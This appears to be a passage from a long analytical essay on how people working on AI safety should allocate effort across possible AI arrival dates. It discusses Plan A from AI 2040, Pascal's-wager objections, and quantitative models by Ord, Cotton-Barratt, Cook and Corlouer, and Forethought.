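Yudkowsky also distrusted the probabilities that people give their schemes. He expected AI alignment to be full of unforeseen failures, as rocketry is. He guessed that a plan that looked certain to work on paper might have a 50% chance in reality, and that a plan that looked 40% likely had essentially no chance. These discounts are severe, and he offered no data for them. He also thought desperate schemes usually do harm, because they take people and money away from work that could have helped. He expected that if humanity survived, it would be through luck that nobody had specified in advance, and that the people able to use that luck would be those who had kept an accurate picture of their situation.

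Anyone who plans around AI arriving late only because it is the hopeful case will have nothing ready if AI later looks likely to come early. Ladish's version is less exposed to this problem because he kept considering the short timeline and treated the extra years as something to work for.

### Playing to your outs

Before he asked his question about medians, Ladish had replied to Yudkowsky in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (Ladish, 2022). He accepts for the sake of argument that humanity is probably doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival, but he objects to the slogan of dying with dignity, which made him think of terminally ill patients ending their lives. His alternative comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind and tries to limit the damage will almost always lose. A good player instead works out which cards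 could still win the game, called "outs", and plays as if one of them is coming, even if that is unlikely.

Ladish thinks this is the same strategy as Yudkowsky's with a more motivating name. He says people should not bet on one unlikely scheme, and that someone with no outs should spend their time looking for some. He thinks any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and that it is legitimate to work on one of them even if the others look unlikely to come together in time.

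He distinguishes an assumption that is merely comfortable from a condition that every route to survival shares. Suppose survival requires three independent things, each with a 10% chance. Someone who raises one of them to 20% doubles the chance of survival, from 0.1% to 0.2%. They have not assumed anything false, and the low total is no reason to prefer a different plan if every other plan needs the same three things. This depends on their being right about what survival requires.

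Several readers thought the card game analogy misleads here, because a Magic player knows the deck, while people facing advanced AI do not know their outs. One reader warned against assuming that a supposed out is real, or that the known outs are a large share of the total. Someone who plays hard for the outs they can think of may destroy others without noticing. For example, suppose a known out has a 2% chance of saving humanity and the unknown ones add up to 8%. A reckless campaign that raises the known chance to 3% but cuts the unknown chance to 6% would lower the total from 10% to 9%.

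Another reader pointed out that one out may be that the next few turns go better than expected, in which case ordinary good play beats any gamble. A third imagined 100 people, each playing to a different out, and expected them to work at cross-purposes.

Ladish agreed that finding outs is very hard and said he knew of none, though he was working on things that an out might require. He still thought that having too few people trying to make good plans was a bigger problem than having too many dangerous plans, and said that Yudkowsky's constant criticism had demotivated a leading alignment researcher. The reader who raised the danger replied that doing great damage takes far less skill than solving the problem, so even a few people who adopt a drastic plan could outweigh many who adopt sensible ones. That seems right, and it favours outs that do little harm if they fail, such as research, or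 preparation for an agreement that governments might one day want.

### A plan for unusual political will

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, released *AI 2040*, a very detailed preparation of this kind. It describes a "Plan A" in which the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at everything, from 2030 to 2040. The group says it is recommending this plan, not predicting it. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario assumes America makes only good choices while every other country behaves as it naturally would, including by trying to thwart America.

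In the scenario, the American president proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. The deal does not require either government to trust the other. As Hamamoto (2026) describes it in *What Is AI 2040?*, the owners of large data centres declare their chips, each country sends inspectors to the other, and all new AI training stops for the first year. By the end of that year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its computing power. Training then resumes in public view. In 2035, when AI matches the top human experts in every field, the countries pause again and use those AIs to work on alignment. In 2040, the two countries begin to move carefully towards superintelligence.

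Delay also carries risks. Alexander gives three reasons not to wait fifty years: treaties break down, a hidden project using 1.5% of the chips could eventually catch up, and better technology will make dangerous AI possible on hardware too small to track. Kokotajlo adds, in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, that computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the race could restart with 10 or even 100 times as much of it if the deal failed. The plan therefore calls for destroying the new data centres if the agreement collapses.

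Ten years might not be enough either. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone probably could not solve alignment in a decade. He finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed could solve it in a few years. He cites roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A.

The authors do not expect any of this to happen by default. Rodriguez and Cox report their odds for Plan A, or something like it, as 5–20%, and Hamamoto, who checked the scenario's supplements in October, gives 3–15%. Kokotajlo had already changed his own estimate when he discussed the plan with Lawfare. Eli Lifland, another author, estimated how each of the main strategies would turn out if the United States attempted it from early 2029, though he said he was very unsure of the exact figures. The last column adds the slope of the logistic curve at each of his estimates.

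| Strategy | Chance that it happens (five authors) | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI (Lifland) | Slope, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 3–15% | 72% | 0.20 |
| B: sabotage China's AI projects | 8–15% | 50% | 0.25 |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% | 0.25 |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% | 0.24 |
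| D: race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% | 0.19 |

On these figures, the slopes are almost equal, so the logistic curve gives no reason to prepare for Plan A rather than for a race. Plan A would have to be nearly as likely as the race to be the better one to prepare for. But for someone who thinks the chance of survival is 1% in a race and 50% in a slowdown, Plan A only has to be about 3.8% likely, and nearly all of the authors' range is above that. So even among people who agree about the odds of a deal, the case for preparing depends on how bad they think the alternative is.

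Lifland's figures give a strong reason to make the deal more likely. Each percentage point of probability that moves from the race to Plan A raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 0.47 points. If the race has a 40% chance, safety work that helps only in a race would have to improve the outcome there by about 1.2 points to do as much good as that one-point shift. Preparation also helps with persuasion, because governments can more easily agree to inspections that they already know how to carry out. Alexander thinks the devices for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to get ready.

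According to Alexander, Kokotajlo also wants the plan to serve as a minimum standard, so that voters who hear a politician's proposal for AI ask where it leads and whether the result is as good. Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, when whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes the future. Hamamoto explains that Kokotajlo's group thinks most AI policies prove unworkable when someone tries to write a detailed story in which they succeed, so it tested its own policy this way.

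### How critics took it

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the early responses. Marius Hobbhahn first thought that too many improbable things had to go right, but then decided that this reflected the difficulty of the problem and that the plan was a good one. His first reaction is close to Yudkowsky's worry about piled-up assumptions, but Plan A gives a probability for the whole plan instead of quietly assuming each step. Ryan Greenblatt, one of its authors, adds that a partial or badly executed version would still help. If he is right, multiplying the odds of every step would understate the plan's value.

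Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts, complained that the scenario mixes hopes with forecasts, so it is hard to tell which parts to aim for. Others doubted the scenario's politics. One critic thought China would accept equality with America but not a deal that preserves an American lead. A reader on the group's own blog expected the US government to take over the AI companies before it signed anything with China.

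The economist Maxwell Tabarrok challenged the value of extra time, asking what anyone could have worked out about making a 2026 model safe if AI had paused in 2023. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, replied that Plan A keeps scaling AI up to the level of top experts and pauses only then. This is a reasonable answer, because researchers would have the dangerous systems, or similar ones, to study. It also means that some of the time gained by an early pause could be wasted.

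People disagree more deeply about whether superintelligence is coming at all. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the scenario implausible, and Naam called its proposals "profoundly authoritarian" and said the threat was invented. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said he would side with the critics if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to the authors if he expected superintelligence in 2030, but he didn't know which was true. He proposed that both sides agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make them more open to a slowdown. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since people have already crossed many supposed red lines.

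People more pessimistic than the plan's authors also criticized it. Nate Soares of MIRI doubted that Plan A would work as written, but thought it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut AI development down completely. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement used Ladish's phrase and argued that people should put most of their energy into preparing for unlikely futures in which they get lucky. The commenter considered a sudden surge of political will one of the most likely forms of luck, but thought Plan A would waste it because public research might lead someone to an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter wanted to restrict what researchers could tell one another.

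Kokotajlo replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe, though he was open to them if the political will appeared. Another participant asked how a deal could last once both governments had the algorithm and could run it in secret. The commenter answered that any delay gives more time for a miracle. They said they probably could not guess what it would be, but if they had to, they might suggest a rescue by space aliens. This answer is consistent with not knowing one's outs, but it gives no way to estimate what the extra time is worth.

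Timing may be the plan's most immediate problem. In the plan, the president acts in 2029, a year before AI research would otherwise be fully automated. But Rodriguez and Cox report that in July Kokotajlo's median forecast for that automation was the end of 2028, so he thought the deal was about as likely as not to come too late. The authors published tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August rather than wait for 2029, and Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee in September. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

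## The same wager made for short timelines

A planner who fears that AI will arrive before anyone is ready can make the same wager on short timelines. In the funder's example, the slow project won because a 5% chance of a late arrival came with twenty times the payoff. If the 5% chance is of an early arrival instead, and the quick project has the larger payoff, the quick project wins by the same 5 to 4.75. The same reasoning can therefore lead one funder to conclude that we should act as if AI will come late, and another that we should act as if it will come soon.

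Pascal's wager has the same weakness, which is the point of the many-gods objection.

### Rival gods

The French philosopher Denis Diderot dismissed Pascal's wager by remarking that an imam could argue the same way. Duncan develops this objection in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*. Suppose one possible god saves only Christians and another saves only Muslims. Both faiths then have infinite expected value, so the wager gives no reason to choose one over the other. It still gives a reason to choose either over unbelief, which has only finite expected value. An unbeliever can answer by giving a probability above zero to a god who saves only sceptics, without having to believe in that god.

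| | God who saves Christians | God who saves Muslims | God who saves sceptics | No god |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose Christianity | ∞ | finite | finite | finite |
| Choose Islam | finite | ∞ | finite | finite |
| Choose neither | finite | finite | ∞ | finite |

Every row now has infinite expected value. Duncan thinks this proves too much. With an infinite prize, a lottery ticket that almost always wins has the same expected value as one that wins one time in a million, but anyone would choose the first.

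He therefore replaces infinity with a finite number H, as large as one likes. Christianity then beats unbelief when

p(C) − p(S) > f / H

where p(C) and p(S) are the probabilities of the god who saves Christians and the god who saves sceptics, and f is the worldly advantage of unbelief. If H is a trillion and f is 1, a difference of just over one in a trillion is enough. So the choice depends almost entirely on which god is likelier, and Duncan argues that nobody can justify ranking the Christian one higher. The Gospels are some evidence for it, but he notes that they contradict each other in places and that their writers were not eyewitnesses.

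AI planners are in a better position than Pascal's bettor. Their payoffs are finite, and they have some evidence about dates, so one timeline can clearly deserve more effort than another. But high leverage in one timeline isn't enough to show that it does. They have to multiply probability by leverage for both.

### The case for acting on early arrival

Delaney's *What timelines to act on* (2026) gives four reasons to concentrate on early arrival. One is neglect. If AI comes soon, few people will have had the chance to work on making it safe, so each of them matters more. If the field grows by 10% a year, about 9.4 times as much work will be done over twenty years as over five, so work done today is a much larger share of the total if AI arrives in five years.

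The near future is also easier to predict. AI that arrives soon will probably resemble today's systems, and much the same companies and governments will be in charge. If it comes decades from now, through some other technique and after a long slump in the field, it is less clear what anyone should do about it today.

The danger may also be greatest if AI arrives early. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early, with a 30% risk of catastrophe, and an 80% chance of arriving late, with a 3% risk. The total risk is 6% + 2.4% = 8.4%, and early arrivals account for about 71% of it. Jeffrey Ladish made the opposite calculation. He considered only futures where humanity survives and found that AI arrives late in most of them.

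Neither calculation measures where effort does the most good. On the logistic curve, the early case scores 0.2 × 0.21 = 0.042 and the late one 0.8 × 0.029 = 0.023. Early arrival still scores higher, but by 1.8 to 1 instead of the 2.5 to 1 calculated from the risks alone. For people who think catastrophe is very likely, Delaney counts "playing to your outs" as a reason to plan for late arrival.

The last reason is that people who prepare for an early arrival still have time to make a new plan if AI doesn't come. Someone who prepared for 2050 and sees AI coming in 2029 has far less time to change plans. I would call this the best of the four reasons if all work could wait, but some of it can't.

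Work that must happen in sequence loses much from a late start. Delaney gives movement building and some international agreements as examples. If a movement grows by 10% a year, starting five years late leaves it 38% smaller at any later date, until growth levels off. At 20% a year, it is 60% smaller. A project that needs 18 years of steps in a fixed order is worthless if AI comes in 20 years and it starts five years late. Reprogenetics is like this. The option to switch is therefore worth most for work that people can do quickly, such as drafting a law, and least for work that takes a generation.

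There are other reasons to favour late arrival. Many people in AI safety are young and will have more influence in twenty years. A later American government may be easier to persuade than the Trump administration. The very best futures may need a slow, careful transition, although a late arrival might give China a better chance of leading it.

Delaney leans towards early arrival and suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile, the date by which a person thinks AI is 30% likely to have arrived. That is around 2033 on Toby Ord's curve and about 2028 on Daniel Kokotajlo's curve from early 2026. Delaney calls this suggestion very simplistic, and thinks people should specialise even if they agree about the dates, with employees of AI companies concentrating on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones.

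### A 1% chance

Other arguments for taking early arrival seriously need much lower probabilities. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Chappell (2026) argues that humanity will eventually build superintelligence, because nothing in principle prevents it, and that we should reasonably allow at least a 1% chance of this happening within five years. Since nobody can be confident that humanity would survive it for long, Chappell concludes that the risk warrants urgent research and precautions.

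Chappell's argument is more modest than a wager on short timelines. He doesn't ask anyone to act as if superintelligence will arrive in five years, and he leaves open what the precautions should be. His 1% is the minimum chance that it arrives in that time, not the chance of catastrophe or of preventing one. Suppose that superintelligence would bring a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that a research programme could remove a hundredth of that risk. The programme's chance of preventing a catastrophe within five years is then 1% × 10% × 1%, or 1 in 100,000. That is still ten times Lewis's cautious threshold of 1 in a million, but a single researcher's share of it might fall below the threshold.

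One commenter thought even 1% was too high, arguing that the chance for a typical decade is far lower and that current language models lack abilities general intelligence needs, such as noticing what they can't do and learning it efficiently. Chappell replied that this is not a typical decade, given its surprising progress and the number of worried experts. Another participant started from a 25% chance over the next century, or 2.5% per decade if spread evenly. They divided that by five to be cautious and still thought the resulting 0.5% was worth worrying about.

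The commenter also argued that even at 1%, AI safety would be a poor cause, because it already gets plenty of attention and nobody can study a technology that doesn't exist. This objection concerns leverage and would matter at any probability. It is too strong as stated, since people can study the systems that exist now, but it is fair in that Chappell's premises don't show that any particular precaution works.

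A third participant in effect raised the many-gods objection. He or she said that far more professors believe in Hinduism than in near-term AGI, and that the stakes there are also very large, and asked whether everyone should therefore give Hinduism more than 1%. The reply was that supernatural claims conflict with basic science, whereas AGI doesn't, and some of the world's most innovative companies are trying to build it. That is a good reason to treat the two differently, but it doesn't establish how likely near-term AGI is. Forecasts this low are also very hard to test, since, as the same critic pointed out, ten uneventful years would fit a forecast of 2% about as well as one of 1 in 50,000.

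### Doctorow and Bengio

In April 2026, the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow appeared on a panel in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning. Bengio said several times that because AI might become superhuman and do terrible harm, it was wildly irresponsible not to take precautions. Doctorow later compared this argument to Pascal's wager in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), a post on his blog Pluralistic.

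The two men have very different probabilities in mind. Doctorow gives no figure, but he doesn't think that current techniques will lead to intelligence, so his probability is presumably close to zero. Bengio told Robert Wiblin in an interview that even a 1% chance of something going really badly wrong was unacceptable to him, but he was describing the risk he would reject, not estimating it. Doctorow describes him as very certain that AI is about to become superhuman. If Bengio is right about that, he is recommending ordinary caution, and the comparison with Pascal works only for someone who already shares Doctorow's doubts.

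Doctorow himself objects by asking, "how do you know when you've lost?" He says people have already spent more than $1.4 trillion trying to create a god out of software, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants another $2–3 trillion. If that fails, the next step could be Elon Musk's proposal to surround the sun with solar collectors, and Doctorow sees no reason why the effort would stop there.

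This is a better objection to investors than to Bengio, who is asking for precautions. Someone who bets on AI within five years can also lose, if five years pass without it. The problem arises if they keep renewing the bet. At a constant hazard rate of 10% a year, the chance of AI within the next five years is 41%, and it is still 41% after twenty years of waiting, unless the forecaster lowers the rate.

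Pluralistic also lists dangers that Doctorow thinks are already here. Companies may replace workers with AI that can't do their jobs, and the stock market may crash when investors lose faith. These dangers are somewhat like rival gods in Pascal's wager, because someone who fears them most would spend money and attention differently. Bengio wants AI built as an open, auditable "digital public good", and Doctorow wants the same for the software that people already depend on. Doctorow proposes that they build that software first. If superhuman AI is still a threat afterwards, he will help recruit the engineers who built the software.

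An option that does well in every column of the table can be justified without a wager. But open firmware for tractors seems unlikely to help anyone control a superintelligence, and postponing Bengio's work, as the deal does, is harmful if he is right about the dates.

### Older models of when to work

In the mid-2010s, the early arrival of advanced AI was considered unlikely. Ord's 2014 paper, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040. Among leading AI researchers, the median was 2050. Those dates left 25 to 35 years, and Ord asked which work to do first.

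His main reason for delay was nearsightedness, meaning that research on a distant threat may address the wrong risk or the wrong solution, or may be work someone else would have done anyway. He thought specific research done early could easily be worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later. Correcting the field's course, acquiring skills and influence, and attracting people do benefit from an early start. An hour of early movement building might produce a hundred hours of work later. He was least sure that an early start helps research that must go through many stages in order, because examples from business suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

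Ord therefore recommended about a decade of strategy, training and growth, with more direct research in the decades after. These guesses depended on the dates in the survey. That decade ended in 2024, and with today's shorter timelines, the same reasoning favours much more direct work.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned some of these considerations into a formula. He compared AI arriving soon (S), within 20 years, with AI arriving later (L), 20 to 70 years away. The value v of a little extra work on each is related by

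v(S) / v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant present work will be to it, and r is all the work that people will ever do on it before AI arrives. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied the estimates:

| Factor | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, p(S)/p(L) | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of present work, n(S)/n(L) | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
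| Total work, r(L)/r(S) | 10 | 1.4–30 |

The medians multiply to 3.3, so extra work on early arrival was about three times as valuable even though early arrival was much less likely. But the estimates varied widely, and the product ranges from 0.12 using all the lowest figures to 153 using all the highest.

That model assumes that present work doesn't attract more work later. Cotton-Barratt also tried assuming the opposite, that the fields grow exponentially and any added work grows with them. The answer then depends on the probabilities and on how much work people have already done. The medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so late-arrival work is worth about one and a half times as much as early-arrival work. He concluded that neither case beats the other by several orders of magnitude, and tentatively favoured more work on early arrival. He suspected that people avoided that work because they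 would probably look silly afterwards.

He counts arrival by 2035 as "soon". The median estimate implies about an 18% chance of that, leaving aside arrivals more than 70 years away. Kokotajlo's curve from early 2026 gives about 76% for nearly the same period. For someone who accepts that curve, early arrival is more likely than late arrival and probably still more neglected, so working on it isn't a wager.

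Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, asked how fast funders should spend their money. They imagined a single funder with about $4 billion for AI safety, who can spend it on research, spend it on influence over AI developers, or invest it. The chance of success if AGI arrives in year t, Q(t), is an S-shaped function of the research and influence accumulated by then. The funder maximises the total of

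Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt)

over all years, where p(t) is the probability that AGI arrives in year t. The discount rate d, which they set at 2%, covers other disasters that could make the work useless.

They found that funders should spend between 5% and 35% of their capital each year in the 2020s, compared with at most 3% in practice. The best rate was highest when the median AGI date was 2030 and the safety problem was hard. With the same difficulty but a median of 2040 or 2050, the best rate fell below 10%.

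Cook and Corlouer also tested both wagers. A funder who expects AGI by about 2030 should only occasionally save money in case it arrives late. Saving makes sense when success is unlikely now but a few decades of preparation could raise the odds to the steep part of the S-curve, other disasters are unlikely, and influence either stays affordable or matters little. A funder whose median estimate is 2050 should sometimes spend quickly in case AGI arrives early, especially if influence is essential and will soon cost more.

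The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and the results depend on the authors' guesses for them. It leaves out most research funded by others, which they consider its biggest weakness, and assumes that spending can't delay AGI. Saving for a late arrival also has risks. Their estimate of the available money included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX went bankrupt weeks later.

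### Why diminishing returns weaken both wagers

In the funder's example, every unit of effort does as much good as the one before. Cotton-Barratt assumed instead that the chance of solving a problem grows with the logarithm of the effort. This is reasonable when nobody knows how hard the problem is. If the problem is equally likely to need 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 years of work, each tenfold increase in effort adds the same chance of success. One more unit of effort then raises that chance by an amount proportional to 1/x, where x is the total effort so far.

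Suppose a field divides its effort among several timelines. Timeline i has probability p_i and leverage k_i, and receives a share x_i. The field wants to maximise the sum of

p_i × k_i × ln(x_i)

At the best division, moving a little effort from one timeline to another gains nothing, so p_i × k_i / x_i must be equal for all of them. Since the shares add up to 1,

x_i = p_i × k_i / (p_1 × k_1 + p_2 × k_2 + …)

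Each timeline's share is proportional to its probability times its leverage. A timeline with a 5% probability and four times the leverage of the other gets 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.95), or about 17%. Its share is the same whether it is the short timeline or the long one.

| Leverage of the 5% timeline | Share if returns are constant | Share if returns are logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 0% | 17% |
| 10 times | 0% | 34% |
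| 20 times | 100% | 51% |
| 100 times | 100% | 84% |

Errors also matter much less. Lowering the probability from 5% to 4% reversed the funder's choice, but with logarithmic returns it only lowers the share from 51% to 45%.

The result depends on how fast returns diminish. If value grows with the square root of effort instead, the 17% falls to about 4%. If a problem needs a lot of work before the chance of success rises at all, as at the bottom of an S-curve, splitting effort between timelines may waste it, and concentrating on one can be right. A timeline with enormous leverage would still get nearly all the effort, so diminishing returns offer little protection against Pascal's mugging.

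The shares also depend on how much work other people will do later. In the 17% example, suppose the unlikely timeline is the late one, and future workers will put at least 21% as much effort into it as the whole field has today. Today's workers should then put nothing into the late case, because the early one gains more from each unit of their effort. This example puts a number on the option to switch later, and it doesn't apply to work that has to start now.

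The shares also describe how a whole field should divide its effort, not how each person should. If the late case should get 17% and currently gets 5%, a small donor should give everything to it. If it already gets 30%, the donor should give it nothing. Ord recommends a portfolio of this kind in the Forethought essay, but a donor who wants to use the rule has to know how the field divides its effort now, and nobody has a reliable count.

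## Forethought's comparison of 2027, 2035 and 2045

The value of preventing an AI takeover depends on how good the future would be without one. Prevention is worth less if the world then falls under a dictator. William MacAskill and Mia Taylor think that arguments about leverage have neglected this, and that the value may depend on when AI arrives. They give numerical estimates in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note from January 2026 for Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI.

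Forethought compares 2027, 2035 and 2045 as possible dates for fully automated AI research and development, when AI can do all the work of making better AI. If this happens by the end of 2027, Forethought expects it to happen at one of today's leading American companies, in a world much like the present one. Governments will have spent little on AI safety, and no binding treaty will exist. Progress would be very fast afterwards, because better software alone could drive it.

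By the end of 2035, the United States would probably still lead, but China might have overtaken it, especially if it can make its own advanced chips. AI as good as today's would have had most of a decade to spread through the economy. By 2045, Forethought thinks the two countries are about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation would probably be slower by then, so people might have some time to use AI workers roughly as capable as humans before stronger AI appears.

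Some projects clearly suit one date. Detailed plans that rely on current safety techniques are most useful for 2027. Recruiting high-school students, backing candidates for state office and building up AI safety research in China all take years to produce results, so they suit 2035 or 2045.

### Two kinds of impact

MacAskill and Taylor distinguish two ways of improving the long-term future. Takeover impact is the reduction in the risk of an AI takeover, multiplied by the value of the future if no takeover happens. Trajectory impact is the improvement in the value of that future, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover. Stopping a small group from using AI to seize power is an example of trajectory impact.

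The newsletter version, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, has a formula that adds the two together for any one date:

ΔEV = (Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb)

P is the chance of avoiding a takeover. K is the value of the future if humanity avoids one, on a scale from 0 (as bad as a future after a takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). The letter b marks the default outcome, and x marks the outcome if people make the best use of their resources.

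Suppose the chance of avoiding a takeover is 70% and K is 0.27. Raising the chance to 71% adds 0.01 × 0.27 = 0.0027. Raising K to 0.28 instead adds 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007, more than twice as much. A point of K may be much harder to gain than a point of safety, so trajectory work isn't necessarily the better choice. But anyone who compares dates only by how far they can lower the takeover risk is assuming that K is the same at all of them.

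### What a future without takeover is worth

To estimate K, MacAskill and Taylor assume that nearly all the value lies in reaching a "near-best" future, and that any of four failures in the next century would probably rule one out:

- Fewer than 20 people end up controlling almost all the world's resources.
- Another catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a war between great powers, causes extinction or does lasting damage to civilisation.
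- Too few people have good enough values, meaning values that would lead them to the right ones if they reflected well.
- People reflect badly, for instance by fixing their values too early, or groups with different values fail to strike bargains that would satisfy each of them.

K is the product of the chances of avoiding each failure. Each chance assumes that the world has avoided an AI takeover and the failures listed above that one. A fifth factor covers everything else a near-best future needs. Forethought set this factor to 1 at every date because it had no strong opinion about how the factor varies.

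| Chance of | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
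| K, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| K, recalculated | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.0436 | 0.0681 | 0.0420 |

Taylor's four factors for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not the published 0.14. A last factor of 35% instead of 40% would give 0.14, so she may have changed one number and not the other. With the published product, a future without takeover is worth 1.93 times as much in 2035 as in 2045. With the recalculated product, it is worth 1.75 times as much. MacAskill's ratio rises slightly when recalculated, from 1.58 to 1.62. After the corrections, both of them still rank 2035 first and 2045 last.

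MacAskill's estimates are much lower than Taylor's, mainly because he thinks good enough values are much rarer. He gives some weight to the idea that the only people who have them are already sympathetic to something like utilitarianism, the view that we should do the most good for everyone. His lower estimates don't affect the comparison between dates, since halving K at all three would leave every ratio the same. They do matter to anyone choosing between takeover work and trajectory work, because a future that is worth less by default leaves more to improve.

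The figures for concentration of power come from guesses about who will win. Taylor gives China a 10% chance of a decisive advantage over everyone else if AI research is automated by 2027, and a 50% chance if it takes until 2045. For the United States, her figures are 85% and 35%. She thinks a Chinese victory would lead to extreme concentration of power about half the time. After an American one, the risk would be 22% in 2027 but only 7% in 2045, when slower progress would make a coup harder. The total risk is then

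2027: (0.10 × 0.50) + (0.85 × 0.22) = 23.7%

2045: (0.50 × 0.50) + (0.35 × 0.07) = 27.5%

The totals are similar (she rounds the second down to 25%), but about four-fifths of the 2027 risk comes from an American victory, while about nine-tenths of the 2045 risk comes from a Chinese one.

MacAskill puts the risk that an American victory would end this way at 10–20%, depending on the year. If a Chinese victory were no more likely to do so, and the risk were 20% in 2027 and 10% in 2045, his K would be about 0.045 for 2027 and 0.049 for 2045, so 2045 would overtake 2027. With the same change, Taylor's K would still be higher for 2027 (0.219) than for 2045 (0.197). China also affects the lower rows of the table, so these figures probably understate its effect on the comparison.

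Taylor and MacAskill also rank 2035 above 2045 for partly different reasons. Taylor's estimate for the last factor changes most, falling from 55% in 2035 to 40% in 2045. She worries that with more time, AI will spread ideas that change people's values in ways they would not endorse. MacAskill's estimate for that factor hardly changes. His largest change is in the chance of good enough values, which he expects to be lower if China leads. He is particularly unsure about the last factor, partly because Taylor suggested that only a state with tight control over information might protect people from harmful ideas. If so, a Chinese lead could help there.

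Taylor describes most of her numbers as "illegible guesses", and the authors warn against relying on the results. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily have put the 2027 future first. MacAskill's values for 2027 and 2045 are only 4% apart, so raising his 80.1% for 2045 to about 83% would reverse their order. The authors had expected longer timelines to bring better futures, because an early arrival seemed chaotic, but changed their minds after thinking about China.

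A wager on AI arriving late needs an estimate of this kind, because its payoff depends on what people do with the extra years. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* shows how hard that is to foresee. Nine years before he wrote it, there were no large language models, and since then there has been a pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine. He thinks that by 2035, American export controls may have helped China by giving it a reason to build its own chip industry. Forecasters can use some trends to estimate when AI will arrive, but nobody has a comparable record of predicting which government will lead in 2045 or whether its leaders will have good values.

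### Which date deserves the work

For takeover work, K is highest in the 2035 case. By Taylor's published figures, a person should therefore concentrate on 2027 only if they can reduce takeover risk by at least 29% more in that case than in the 2035 case. By MacAskill's, the reduction must be at least 54% greater. Someone who could lower the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would have to lower it by about 1.3 points (Taylor) or 1.5 points (MacAskill) in the 2027 case.

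Forethought finds this plausible for researchers and policymakers who know the field well and can start at once. With so little time, skilled people would be scarcer than money. But the comparison was written in January, with almost two years left until the end of 2027. When METR reported on Anthropic in November, less than 14 months remained, so even an experienced researcher could now finish much less.

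Funders have more reason to aim at dates nearer 2035. It would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years, since new organisations and researchers take time to develop. The supply of money and people can also grow. The effective altruism movement, which has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety, has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates it would be 2.1 to 6 times as large after eight years and 5.6 to 55 times as large after eighteen. The top figure is hard to believe, and Forethought acknowledges that a movement can fizzle out or drift from its values.

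A slower transition might also let funders hire AI researchers in enormous numbers, without finding and training each one. But governments and other donors would have had longer to act, and the risk would probably be lower, which leaves less for any one funder to do. Forethought concludes that work on takeover risk has the most leverage if AI arrives in 2 to 10 years, with direct work best suited to the near end of that range and money to the far end.

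The value of trajectory work depends on the chance of avoiding a takeover, which Forethought expects to rise with time. It expects this because people will know more about alignment, more of them will be working on it, and slower progress will make it easier to use weaker, trusted AIs to supervise stronger ones. Its best counterargument is that today's AI may be unusually safe because it learns from human writing and so gets a good grasp of human values. A system built by some later method might lack that grasp.

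Forethought gives no figures for the chance of avoiding a takeover, but that chance can't exceed 100%, which limits how much it can favour a late date. If it is 60% in 2027, the same improvement is worth at most 1.67 times as much in 2045. If it is only 5% in 2027, the improvement could be worth up to 20 times as much in 2045. So this argument for late dates is strong mainly for people who are very pessimistic about early ones.

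It is also unclear whether improvements will be easier to make later. People will understand the problems better, but they may have less influence. Many AI safety researchers now work at or with the leading companies, and they would lose that access if governments took over the work or it moved to China. MacAskill and Taylor therefore only tentatively recommend that people who want to improve the future focus on dates such as 2045.

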